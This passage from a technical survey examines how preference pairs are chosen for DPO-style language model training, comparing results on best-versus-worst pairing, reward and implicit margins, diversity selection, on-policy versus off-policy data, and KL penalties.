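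| Step size (multiple of default) | INPO: AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO: AlpacaEval 2 | INPO: Arena-Hard | DENPO: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The starting model scored 28.6% and 36.4%, and XPO reached 40.8% and 45.3%. At the default step size, DENPO does no better than INPO. It does better at larger step sizes, where INPO's scores drop and eventually fall below the starting model's. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, and the standard deviations across runs are between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

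Better exploration could explain this pattern, but so could the stabilising term, which should matter most when steps are large. The methods also chose pairs differently. INPO sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the 70% of pairs with the largest reward margins, while DENPO compared two responses and trained on every prompt. These results therefore cannot show how much the exploring policy contributed. The training preferences came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so the experiment did not test the circular preferences that motivate the Nash approach.

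The INPO results also show that Llama-3 did not resemble the example in the proof of the worst-case theorem. The default runs used $\beta = 0.0025$, for which the factor $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ is $e^{100}$, so INPO would have made no progress in that example. With Llama-3, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 17 points in three rounds without an exploring policy.

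## Choosing a pair from several candidates

Most recipes generate more candidate responses than they train on. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs, so a developer has to choose which ones to use. The usual rule, which Dong and colleagues follow, is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

### Best against worst

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) called the rule of pairing the best and worst of N responses *West-of-N*, combining "worst" and "best-of-N". They used it to train reward models, where the argument for it is simplest. They first trained a base preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from the fine-tuned policy and used the base model to pick the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal parts human and synthetic pairs.

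The base model compares two responses at a time, so judging every pair among the 64 would take 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 94: 32 opening matches, 31 more among the winners and 31 among the losers.

One experiment compared several ways of choosing the synthetic pairs on a task of summarising forum posts. Accuracy is how often the new reward model agrees with held-out human labels. The win rate is how often a separate preference model prefers the response that the reward model ranks highest out of 64 to a single sample from the fine-tuned policy.

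| Synthetic pairs added | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst responses | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The base model supplied all the synthetic labels, so the difference comes from which pairs it had to label. Two random responses are often hard to rank, and the base model's mistakes on them become training data. It makes fewer mistakes when the responses are far apart in quality. Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are always within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, the label on the best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as the number of candidates grows without limit. The proof assumes that every prompt has some pair of responses in which one is certain to be preferred. If the largest reward gap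 is 3, the better response in even the clearest pair is preferred only 95% of the time, and with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the guarantee drops from 90% to 85%.

The expected score gap between the best and worst responses grows with the number of candidates. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap is 1.13 standard deviations for 2 candidates, 2.06 for 4, 2.85 for 8 and 3.53 for 16, with each doubling adding less than the one before.

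### What an obvious comparison can teach

Even a reliable label adds almost no information when the winner is predictable. A learner who already knows the odds can gain at most the label's entropy, which falls from 1 bit when both responses are equally likely to win to 0 when the winner is certain.

What a learner can gain also depends on what it wants to know. As an illustration, suppose it knows the relative quality of responses but not the scale of the reward, meaning how strong a preference a given difference in quality produces. If the known difference is $g$ and the unknown scale is $s$, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(sg)$. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down an unknown quantity, is then

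$$I(s) = g^2\,\sigma(sg)\,\big(1 - \sigma(sg)\big) = \frac{m^2\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}{s^2}, \qquad m = sg.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $m \tanh(m/2) = 2$, so the information is greatest at a margin of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Very close and very unequal pairs provide little information about the scale, because whatever its value, the winner is close to random in the first case and almost always the same in the second.

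The next table applies both measures to best-against-worst selection, on the assumption that one standard deviation of score equals one unit of Bradley-Terry reward.

| Candidates | Expected gap | Better response wins | Entropy of the label | Information about scale (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 76% | 0.80 bits | 54% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 89% | 0.51 bits | 97% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 95% | 0.31 bits | 96% |
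| 16 | 3.53 | 97% | 0.19 bits | 78% |

These figures do not identify a best number of candidates for real training. If one standard deviation equalled half a unit of reward, the maximum would move to a gap of 4.8 standard deviations, which requires about 75 candidates. If the goal were to estimate the margin of one pair instead of the scale, the information would be $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is greatest when the two responses are equally good.

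The calculation also assumes that the judge's choice between the same two responses can vary. When a reward model labels the pair, the response with the higher score always wins, and DPO uses only that label, not the size of the score gap. Two responses with nearly equal scores therefore get the same initial gradient weight as the best and worst of 400.

### A rejected response that is not the very worst

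Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how the choice of pair affects a policy. They ran a single round of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When they paired the best candidate with the worst, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 45.2% with 5 candidates per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

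To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. (In this experiment $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, not the sigmoid function.) They then picked out seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 pairs, and they trained a separate policy on each kind of pair for each of the four models. They repeated eleven of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, with these length-controlled win rates:

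| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response has the highest score, rejecting a response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$ or $\mu$ gives win rates within a point of each other. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so the standard error of each win rate is about 1.8 points. Rejecting either the very worst response or one almost as good as the chosen response clearly does harm. These results support a looser claim than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that rejecting the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is crucial.

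Unless the real scores have a long lower tail, the very worst response is a poor choice because of the response itself rather than the width of the score gap. With 400 normally distributed scores, the highest and lowest lie about three standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest with $\mu - 2\sigma$ therefore gives a gap of about $5\sigma$, and so does pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the lowest. But the first pairing gives a win rate of 49.1%, and the second gives 39.4%.

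Rejecting a response only slightly better than the worst is also enough to avoid the problem. About nine of 400 normally distributed scores fall below $\mu - 2\sigma$, so the response closest to that point is roughly the tenth-worst. Rejecting it instead of the worst raised the win rate by seven points. When Xiao and colleagues tried $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$ with 200 samples, the results were about as poor as with the lowest score. This is unsurprising, because 200 samples seldom include scores that low, so the closest response is usually the lowest one.

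They attribute the decline to overfitting, and best-against-worst pairs did produce the lowest training loss without producing the best policy. Their theoretical argument for this is weaker. They reason that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of candidates, which pushes the DPO loss into its flat region and removes the learning signal. However, the DPO loss depends on the implicit margin, which starts at zero for every pair, however wide the reward margin. The loss flattens only as the policy learns to separate the two responses, although it may learn this faster when they are very different.

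Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses may show a kind of failure that the model produces only once in 400 attempts, so making it even rarer changes little of what users see. A response at $\mu - \sigma$ is more likely to contain common mistakes. An extremely low score can also be a scoring error. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the highest-scoring of all $n$ responses and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They use the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if scores are normally distributed, its expected score is only $\mu - 1.16\sigma$. The discrepancy probably matters little because results were similar in that range. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between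 100 and 200.

### Pairs the policy is unsure about

Scoring every candidate takes little compute with a reward model but is expensive with human judges. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the size of the implicit margin to choose which pair to label before anyone judges the responses.

They first trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. They then sampled eight responses from the resulting policy for each of 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they selected one pair to be labelled by PairRM, an open reward model used in place of human labellers. The selected pair was the one with the smallest implicit margin of the 28 possible pairs, the one with the largest, or the first two responses.

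Pairs with the smallest margins worked best, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. Yang and colleagues found the same order when they took one random pair per prompt and ranked the prompts by margin. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the policy clearly worse.

Before labelling, the policy's ranking agreed with PairRM's on about 55% of the small-margin pairs and 63% of the large-margin ones. The policy's lower confidence on the small-margin pairs was justified, but its confidence on the large-margin pairs was often misplaced. This complicates the usual explanation that the policy has nothing left to learn from large-margin pairs. If a large implicit margin is 2 in either direction, the gradient weight is 0.12 for a pair the policy has ranked correctly and 0.88 for one it has ranked incorrectly. With 63% ranked correctly, the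 average weight is 0.40, not far below the 0.50 of a pair with zero margin. Small gradients alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the poor results.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to pairs it is already confident about. They also found that pairs with larger margins tended to coincide with a larger KL divergence between policy and reference, so some of the damage might come from training on unusual text.

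Selecting the pair with the smallest implicit margin favours identical responses, because their margin is always zero, but DPO learns nothing from them. Long responses sampled at a temperature of 1.0, as in this experiment, are rarely identical, but on prompts with short answers a developer would have to remove duplicates first. Human labellers may also take longer to judge pairs with small margins, whereas Yang and colleagues count every label as equally expensive.

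Yang and colleagues ran three rounds with 5,000 labelled pairs in each. Selecting pairs with small margins improved the policy in every round. With random selection, the policy improved moderately at first and then declined.

They also varied how many of the 30,000 prompts each round received, while always selecting the smallest margins. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers.

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
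|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the labelling budget in early rounds, since a better early policy generates better data for later ones. The evidence is weak. An even split scored higher under PairRM, and the front-loaded split scored only 0.4 points higher under GPT-4, less than half the standard error for a benchmark of this size. The theory of Kim and colleagues also calls for a large first batch, but it calls for a large last batch as well.

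### Moderate and shrinking gaps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that moderate reward margins worked best. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs drawn from its own responses and those of other models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored every response from 0 to 9, and they built three datasets of equal size from pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by at least 4.

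Averaged over six benchmarks, training on pairs with a difference of 2 or 3 gave results 1.3 points better than training on pairs with a difference of 1, and 5.4 points better than training on pairs with a difference of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard the leads were 0.2 and 11.8 points, so nearly all the harm there came from wide gaps. Some responses came from other models, so a wide gap may often have reflected a difference between models, which the policy could learn to recognise by style.

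The quality of the chosen response had a larger effect than the score gap. When the distribution of gaps was held the same, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average. The groups could still differ in their prompts, since easy prompts receive more high scores. When He and colleagues added their selection rules one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, selecting for moderate gaps added 0.45 points, and selecting for high scores added another 1.36.

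If a policy learns the obvious distinctions first, it might make sense to start with wide gaps and narrow them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, tried this without any judge. They asked Mistral-7B for a response that deserved 10 out of 10 and used it as the chosen one, then asked for a response that deserved a lower score and rejected it. The requested score for the rejected response rose from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 7 in the third, according to their results. (Their description of the method gives 9 for the third round.)

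| Requested score of the rejected response | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in every round | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| 3, then 5, then 7 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The schedule ended 2.2 points ahead, but Xu and colleagues did not test a run that used a score of 5 or 7 in every round. The improvement could come from the narrower gaps alone, rather than from starting with wide ones. A separate reward model rated responses with higher requested scores as better on average, but nobody checked the label of each pair.

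If the model's responses become more alike over rounds, best-against-worst selection narrows the quality gap between the paired responses even without a schedule. With eight candidates, the expected gap is always 2.85 standard deviations, so it halves when the standard deviation halves. A developer who wants to keep the gap constant would have to sample many more candidates in later rounds.

### Keeping the two margins apart

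Yang and colleagues recommend small margins, while Xiao and colleagues get poor results from them. Most of this conflict arises because the two groups measured different margins. Yang and colleagues selected pairs on which the policy had no clear preference. Xiao and colleagues selected by the reward model's scores, and their small-margin pairs were ones in which neither response was much better than the other. Deng and colleagues found that the two margins are only weakly correlated, so selecting on one does little to constrain the other.

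Shi and colleagues showed that the average update for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(m_\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and $m_\theta$ is the implicit margin. When this difference is positive, the update strengthens the policy's preference for the better response.

| True reward gap | Implicit margin | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.68 |
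| 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −0.40 |

A small implicit margin leads to a large update only if one response is better. The most useful pairs for teaching a new preference have a wide reward gap and an implicit margin that is small or has the wrong sign. Pairs with a large implicit margin are also useful if the responses are about equally good, because training on them corrects the model's unfounded confidence.

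That correction happens only if the judge sometimes picks each response. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response in effect replaces $\sigma(\Delta r)$ with 1. The updates in the last two rows then become 0.50 and 0.05, so training produces a strong preference between two nearly equal responses and never corrects it. This may be why Xiao and colleagues' win rate fell to 28.4% when both responses had very high scores.

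The difference between training a policy and training a reward model also resolves the apparent conflict with Pace and colleagues, who saw no harm from using the worst of 64 responses. A reward model has to recognise bad responses of every kind, while a policy only has to avoid the ones it is prone to writing.

Results from the experiments that used reward scores still differ somewhat. A gap of 4 points on a 9-point scale was harmful in the experiments by He and colleagues, whereas Xiao and colleagues got their best result from a gap of four standard deviations and saw harm only at the very bottom. Their scales are not comparable, so it is unclear whether the results agree on where the harm starts. None of these experiments varied the reward gap and the implicit margin at the same time, so none directly tested whether wide reward gaps and small implicit margins work best together.

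A developer's choice of margin depends largely on which resources are scarce. The implicit margin is available before any labelling, so it suits projects that can collect only a limited number of human judgements, as do more explicit estimates of uncertainty. Once a reward model has scored every candidate, the reward margin requires no extra scoring.

### Selecting for variety

Both margins rate each pair separately, so a dataset made up entirely of good pairs can still repeat the same solution many times. Qin and colleagues designed DIVE to prevent this on mathematics problems, where the developer can identify good responses by their correct final answers and then choose freely among them.

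In each round, DIVE works as follows:

1. The current model writes 10 or 50 solutions to each problem. DIVE adds all the solutions from earlier rounds and separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones.
2. An algorithm called isolation forest removes outliers among the solutions' embeddings, which it identifies by how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest.
3. From the remaining correct solutions, DIVE picks one at random. It then repeatedly adds whichever solution makes the selected set most diverse. It does the same for the incorrect solutions.
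4. DIVE forms up to five pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and trains the model on them. The loss combines DPO with a term that raises the probability of the correct solutions.

Suppose there are four correct solutions, A to D, and DIVE happens to start with A. If the embedding distances from A are 0.05 to B, 0.30 to C and 0.40 to D, DIVE adds D, the farthest. Suppose B and C are both 0.35 from D. The average pairwise distance in the set would then be 0.27 with B and 0.35 with C, so DIVE adds C and leaves out B, which nearly duplicates A.

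The filter comes before the greedy step because, without it, the greedy step tends to pick strange solutions. Qin and colleagues observed that selecting only for diversity could lower accuracy, and suspected that low-quality outliers were the cause.

The table compares DIVE with standard iterative training at 50 new solutions per problem. The diversity scores are for correct solutions, and each column shows the best of six rounds.

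| Measure | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, standard | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Embedding distance | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy, one attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Solved within 50 attempts | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

DIVE increased diversity by about 45% on GSM8K and by 13% to 20% on MATH. Some increase on these two measures was expected, because DIVE uses them to select solutions. But diversity also rose when measured with other embedding models and, on GSM8K, by the number of different equation sequences, so DIVE did more than vary the wording.

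Most of the improvement came from the selection step. On GSM8K, selection alone raised the n-gram score to 0.440, while adding earlier solutions without selecting among them raised it only to 0.348. But reusing earlier solutions meant that fewer had to be generated. With 10 new solutions per round, the pool grew to 60 over six rounds. Building equally large pools from fresh samples took 210 solutions per problem and still gave less variety, presumably because the later models' solutions had already become less varied.

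Accuracy on the first attempt did not fall. The share of MATH problems solved within 50 attempts fell by 2 points, but in the runs with 10 solutions per problem it rose by 3, from 58.0% to 61.0%. All the reported MATH accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems, so a change of 2 points would be 10 problems. Neither change is good evidence of harm or benefit.

The share of problems solved within 50 attempts did not rise consistently, which suggests that DIVE mainly preserved different routes to answers the model could already find. New ways of reaching answers it had previously missed should have raised that share consistently. Standard training had also reduced the diversity of correct solutions by 44% on the problems the model solved most often, but by only 20% on those it solved least often, where a new approach would have been most valuable.

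## Adding responses from other models and earlier data

Pairs chosen from the current model's own responses cannot include an answer that the model never writes. Other models can supply such answers, and public preference datasets contain many of their responses. But when Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs of very good responses, the policy barely improved, because the starting model rarely wrote responses like these. Outside responses seem to help some models much more than others, and more at some points in training.

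### Two rounds in every order

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained each of three models for two rounds of DPO, trying every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses from different models for each prompt. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled two responses to the same prompts from the current model. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, so differences in the results cannot be due to different labellers. They reset the reference model at the start of each round.

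Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 had received only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
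| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from an on-policy first round and 3.1 from an off-policy one, and it did best with two on-policy rounds. Zephyr gained more from an off-policy first round (12.7 points) than from an on-policy one (5.6 points). After its off-policy round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from on-policy data and only 3.0 from more off-policy data.

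The order of the rounds mattered a great deal for Zephyr, which reached 33.3% after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, but 22.2% after the reverse order. The on-policy responses differed between the two runs because Zephyr generated better samples after the off-policy round than before it.

Phi-2's results are harder to interpret. The choice of data never changed its score by more than 1.8 points within a round, and the standard error on this benchmark is about 0.8 points at win rates around 5%.

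Zephyr may have learned from other models to write fuller answers. The off-policy round more than doubled the average length of its answers, while the on-policy round increased it by about half. A model that writes only brief answers will seldom sample fuller ones, so it has little chance to learn that judges prefer them. The length-controlled win rate corrects for length, but not for the extra content that a longer answer can hold.

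### Diversity first, then quality

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model is still poor and seldom generates good responses. It gains most from diverse pairs, which cover a wide range of responses and how the judge ranks them. In the preference fine-tuning stage, the model can already generate good responses and gains most from high-quality pairs. They compare the two stages to exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning.

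On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage throughout, Phi-2 stayed in the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning during its off-policy round. The account fits the first set of results almost by definition, because Sun and colleagues assigned each model to a stage according to which data had helped it more.

To test whether diversity and quality were responsible, they built a third dataset for Zephyr. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses in every pair, using the same prompts, and PairRM labelled them. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, like those in UltraFeedback, but all came from a single model.

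With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a random response from the Llama-3 dataset beat UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time after correction for length. The Llama-3 dataset was therefore higher in quality, and less diverse by Sun and colleagues' measure. The table shows how many points Zephyr gained from each source.

| Source of both responses | Before any preference training | After one off-policy round |
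|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs helped no more than Zephyr's own, although Llama-3 wrote much better answers. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it shows that higher quality alone did not produce UltraFeedback's 12.7-point gain.

The effect of diversity is less clear. Sun and colleagues measured the diversity of a pair as the difference between the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the two responses. This difference does not measure how varied the whole dataset is. It also depends on length, because each token lowers the log-probability of a response. At an average of 0.7 nats per token, a 400-token answer has a log-probability 140 nats lower than a 200-token answer, even if both make the same points.

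UltraFeedback also pairs the response GPT-4 rated highest with a random one of the other three. The quality gaps in these pairs are probably wider than those between two samples from Llama-3, and wider gaps make labels more reliable. The first-round result could therefore come from more reliable labels as much as from greater variety.

In the second round, the Llama-3 pairs did much better than UltraFeedback, as the hypothesis predicts. Zephyr's own pairs did better still, even though Zephyr then scored lower on the benchmark than Llama-3 (20.8% against 24.6%). Sampling close to the model therefore seems to have helped in a way that quality does not explain. However, Zephyr's pairs lead only after correcting for length. The uncorrected win rates were 37.0% with the Llama-3 pairs and 36.9% with Zephyr's own.

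### A test for when to switch

The hypothesis is useful to a developer only if the stage can be identified before training. For this, Sun and colleagues propose a boundary test:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts that have two off-policy responses each.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the judge compare each on-policy response with each off-policy one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
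4. Train on whichever source wins more than half of all the comparisons.

They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

Sun and colleagues base their justification on an imaginary policy that generates each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the judge's reward. They argue that training pairs should come from whichever source is closer to this policy. They measure closeness by how often a source gives the higher probability to whichever of two responses the judge prefers.

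For a pair with one response from each source, Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own response a higher probability than the other response. A source's ranking then matches the judge's exactly when its own response wins, so the measure reduces to counting wins. The assumption held in 84% to 97% of comparisons for the models under training. They could not check it for UltraFeedback, because its responses came from a mixture of models whose probabilities they could not compute.

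The table gives the share of comparisons won by on-policy responses. (The formula printed with the results puts off-policy wins in the numerator, but the scores match the conclusions only if they are on-policy shares.)

| Model | At the start | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
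| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In 14 of the 15 cases, the winning source was also the better one to train on. But four of the five models stayed on the same side of 0.5 throughout, so a fixed choice for each of them would have done just as well. The three weakest models also had win rates below 10% after every round, which makes differences between sources hard to measure. Only Zephyr crossed 0.5, and the test was right in two of its three cases.

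The failure came after Zephyr's on-policy round. On-policy responses won 58% of the comparisons, but the next round added more points with off-policy data (8.5) than with on-policy data (5.5). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the on-policy responses, which won only 46% of the time against UltraFeedback responses in a separate length-controlled comparison.

The two percentages come from different judges. PairRM judged the boundary test, whereas the quality check followed the GPT-4 Turbo procedure used for the Llama-3 dataset, which always uses UltraFeedback's chosen response as the opponent. Some of the difference between the percentages therefore reflects a stronger opponent. But the boundary test was supposed to detect this kind of difference in quality, so if that explanation is right, the test's result was misleading.

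Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary depends on the judge. A biased judge can still show which source suits its own preferences, but these may not match what people want. The win rates also all come from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge.

Another weakness of the test is that it measures only quality. A source that always wrote the same excellent answer would win nearly every comparison, but the model would learn nothing from its pairs because both responses would be identical. The Llama-3 dataset comes close to being a real example. Llama-3's responses would almost certainly have beaten the untrained Zephyr's, so the test would have favoured them, but training on them helped Zephyr no more than training on its own responses.

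Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments on the original three models with the SLiC loss. The pattern was mostly similar, with one severe exception. After an off-policy round, Llama-3's score of 0.66 favoured on-policy data, but an on-policy round then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. With DPO, the same sequence had raised the win rate to 40.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the losses may explain this.

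### One response from each source

In these experiments, both responses in a pair came from the same kind of source. He and colleagues tested pairs with one response from each kind of source. They used the same scoring as in their experiments on score gaps and the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had been through the supervised fine-tuning stage of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. For each prompt, they collected four responses from this model and four from a pool of 16 other open models.

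They then built four datasets:

- pairs of external responses only
- pairs of the model's own responses only
- one of the model's own responses paired with each of the four external ones
- any pair from a set of one own response and four external ones.

Each dataset had four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps. Pairs of one on-policy and one external response had the highest average across six benchmarks, 1.38 points above purely external pairs and 2.56 above purely on-policy pairs. The order was similar when a different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did the scoring.

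The score gaps had the same distribution, so wider gaps cannot explain the advantage of mixed pairs. Better external responses probably don't explain it either. The 16 external models averaged 6.45, compared with 6.69 for the model under training, although nine of them scored higher than it did.

The gain was smaller when He and colleagues had already selected for moderate gaps and high scores. Switching to mixed pairs then added 0.65 points, most of which came from Arena-Hard and WildBench, another benchmark of difficult user requests.

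Purely external pairs beat purely on-policy pairs by about 1.2 points, which agrees with what Sun et al. found for Zephyr. Both results come from the first round of preference training after supervised fine-tuning. He et al. did not run a second round, so it is unknown whether their model would then have gained more from its own responses, as Zephyr did. Sun et al. did not try mixed pairs. The two experiments support using external responses early, but they do not show whether mixed pairs would beat an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one.

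### Why neither source should always win

If one source in mixed pairs supplies all the chosen responses and the other all the rejected ones, the model can reduce its loss just by learning to recognise the source. He et al. tested this setup with each source in turn supplying all the chosen responses.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
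| Either source can be chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Own response chosen, external rejected | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| External response chosen, own rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 |

Always choosing the external response removed nearly all the benefit of training. On LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers, the model scored 5 points lower than it did before training.

He and colleagues suspect that the model learns superficial patterns, since all its responses share a style. Suppose a certain opening phrase appears in 90% of the model's own responses and 10% of external ones. In 82% of mixed pairs, only one response contains the phrase, and in 99% of those pairs it is the model's own. If the model's own response always loses, the phrase predicts the label almost perfectly in those pairs, and the model can learn to avoid it without learning anything about quality. The phrase no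 longer predicts the label if each source wins half the time, regardless of style.

This does not explain why always rejecting the model's own responses was so much worse than always choosing them. He and colleagues point out that when these responses are always rejected, the loss keeps lowering their probability. The toy policy with one logit per response shows where that probability goes. Suppose the model writes its own response 30% of the time and the external one once in a million samples. Lowering the first logit by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 cuts the probability of the model's own response to about 21%. The external response still appears only about twice in a million samples, so nearly all of the lost 9 percentage points go to responses that no judge has compared.

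The problem matters in practice because a natural way to use a stronger model is to treat its answers as chosen and the current model's as rejected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a safer procedure. For a given share of the prompts in a fixed dataset, the fine-tuned model generates several candidates, and the reward model picks the best. That candidate replaces the rejected response in the original pair, and whichever of the two responses now scores higher becomes the chosen one, so the chosen response can come from either source. But if the dataset's responses come from a much stronger model, they will be chosen nearly every time, and the pairs will resemble the harmful case in the table.

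### Fixed pairs, fresh samples for the penalty

Fresh samples can also be useful without labels. Offline DPO's loss doesn't account for what the policy does outside the dataset, and Song and colleagues use unlabelled fresh samples to fix this.

Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model writes A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. The dataset compares only A with B. Two policies can then have the same DPO loss and behave completely differently:

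| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.06 nats |
| Second | 4% | 2% | 94% | 6.3 nats |

Both write A twice as often as B, and the loss measures only that ratio. If the reference model never wrote C, the second policy's KL divergence from it would be infinite. Song and colleagues prove that offline training can produce such policies when the data lack global coverage, even though the DPO loss is derived from an objective that penalises KL divergence.

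Their method, HyPO, adds the penalty back explicitly:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \text{fixed pairs}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a fixed dataset cannot provide it. HyPO estimates it by sampling from the current policy and comparing each sample's probability under the policy and the reference model. The second policy above would write C in most of its samples. C's log-ratio is about 6.8, so the penalty would push its probability back down.

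HyPO requires sampling during training, but no judge, reward model or new labels. Song and colleagues report that it beat DPO on general chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, and on summarisation, where it had a higher win rate and lower divergence. It also reduced the overfitting seen in offline training.

The penalty does not guarantee good coverage. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a small KL divergence can still write some responses far more often than the reference model does. For example, a policy within 0.5 nats of the reference can write a response 5% of the time even if the reference writes it 22,000 times less often. The DPO pairs may contain no information about that response.

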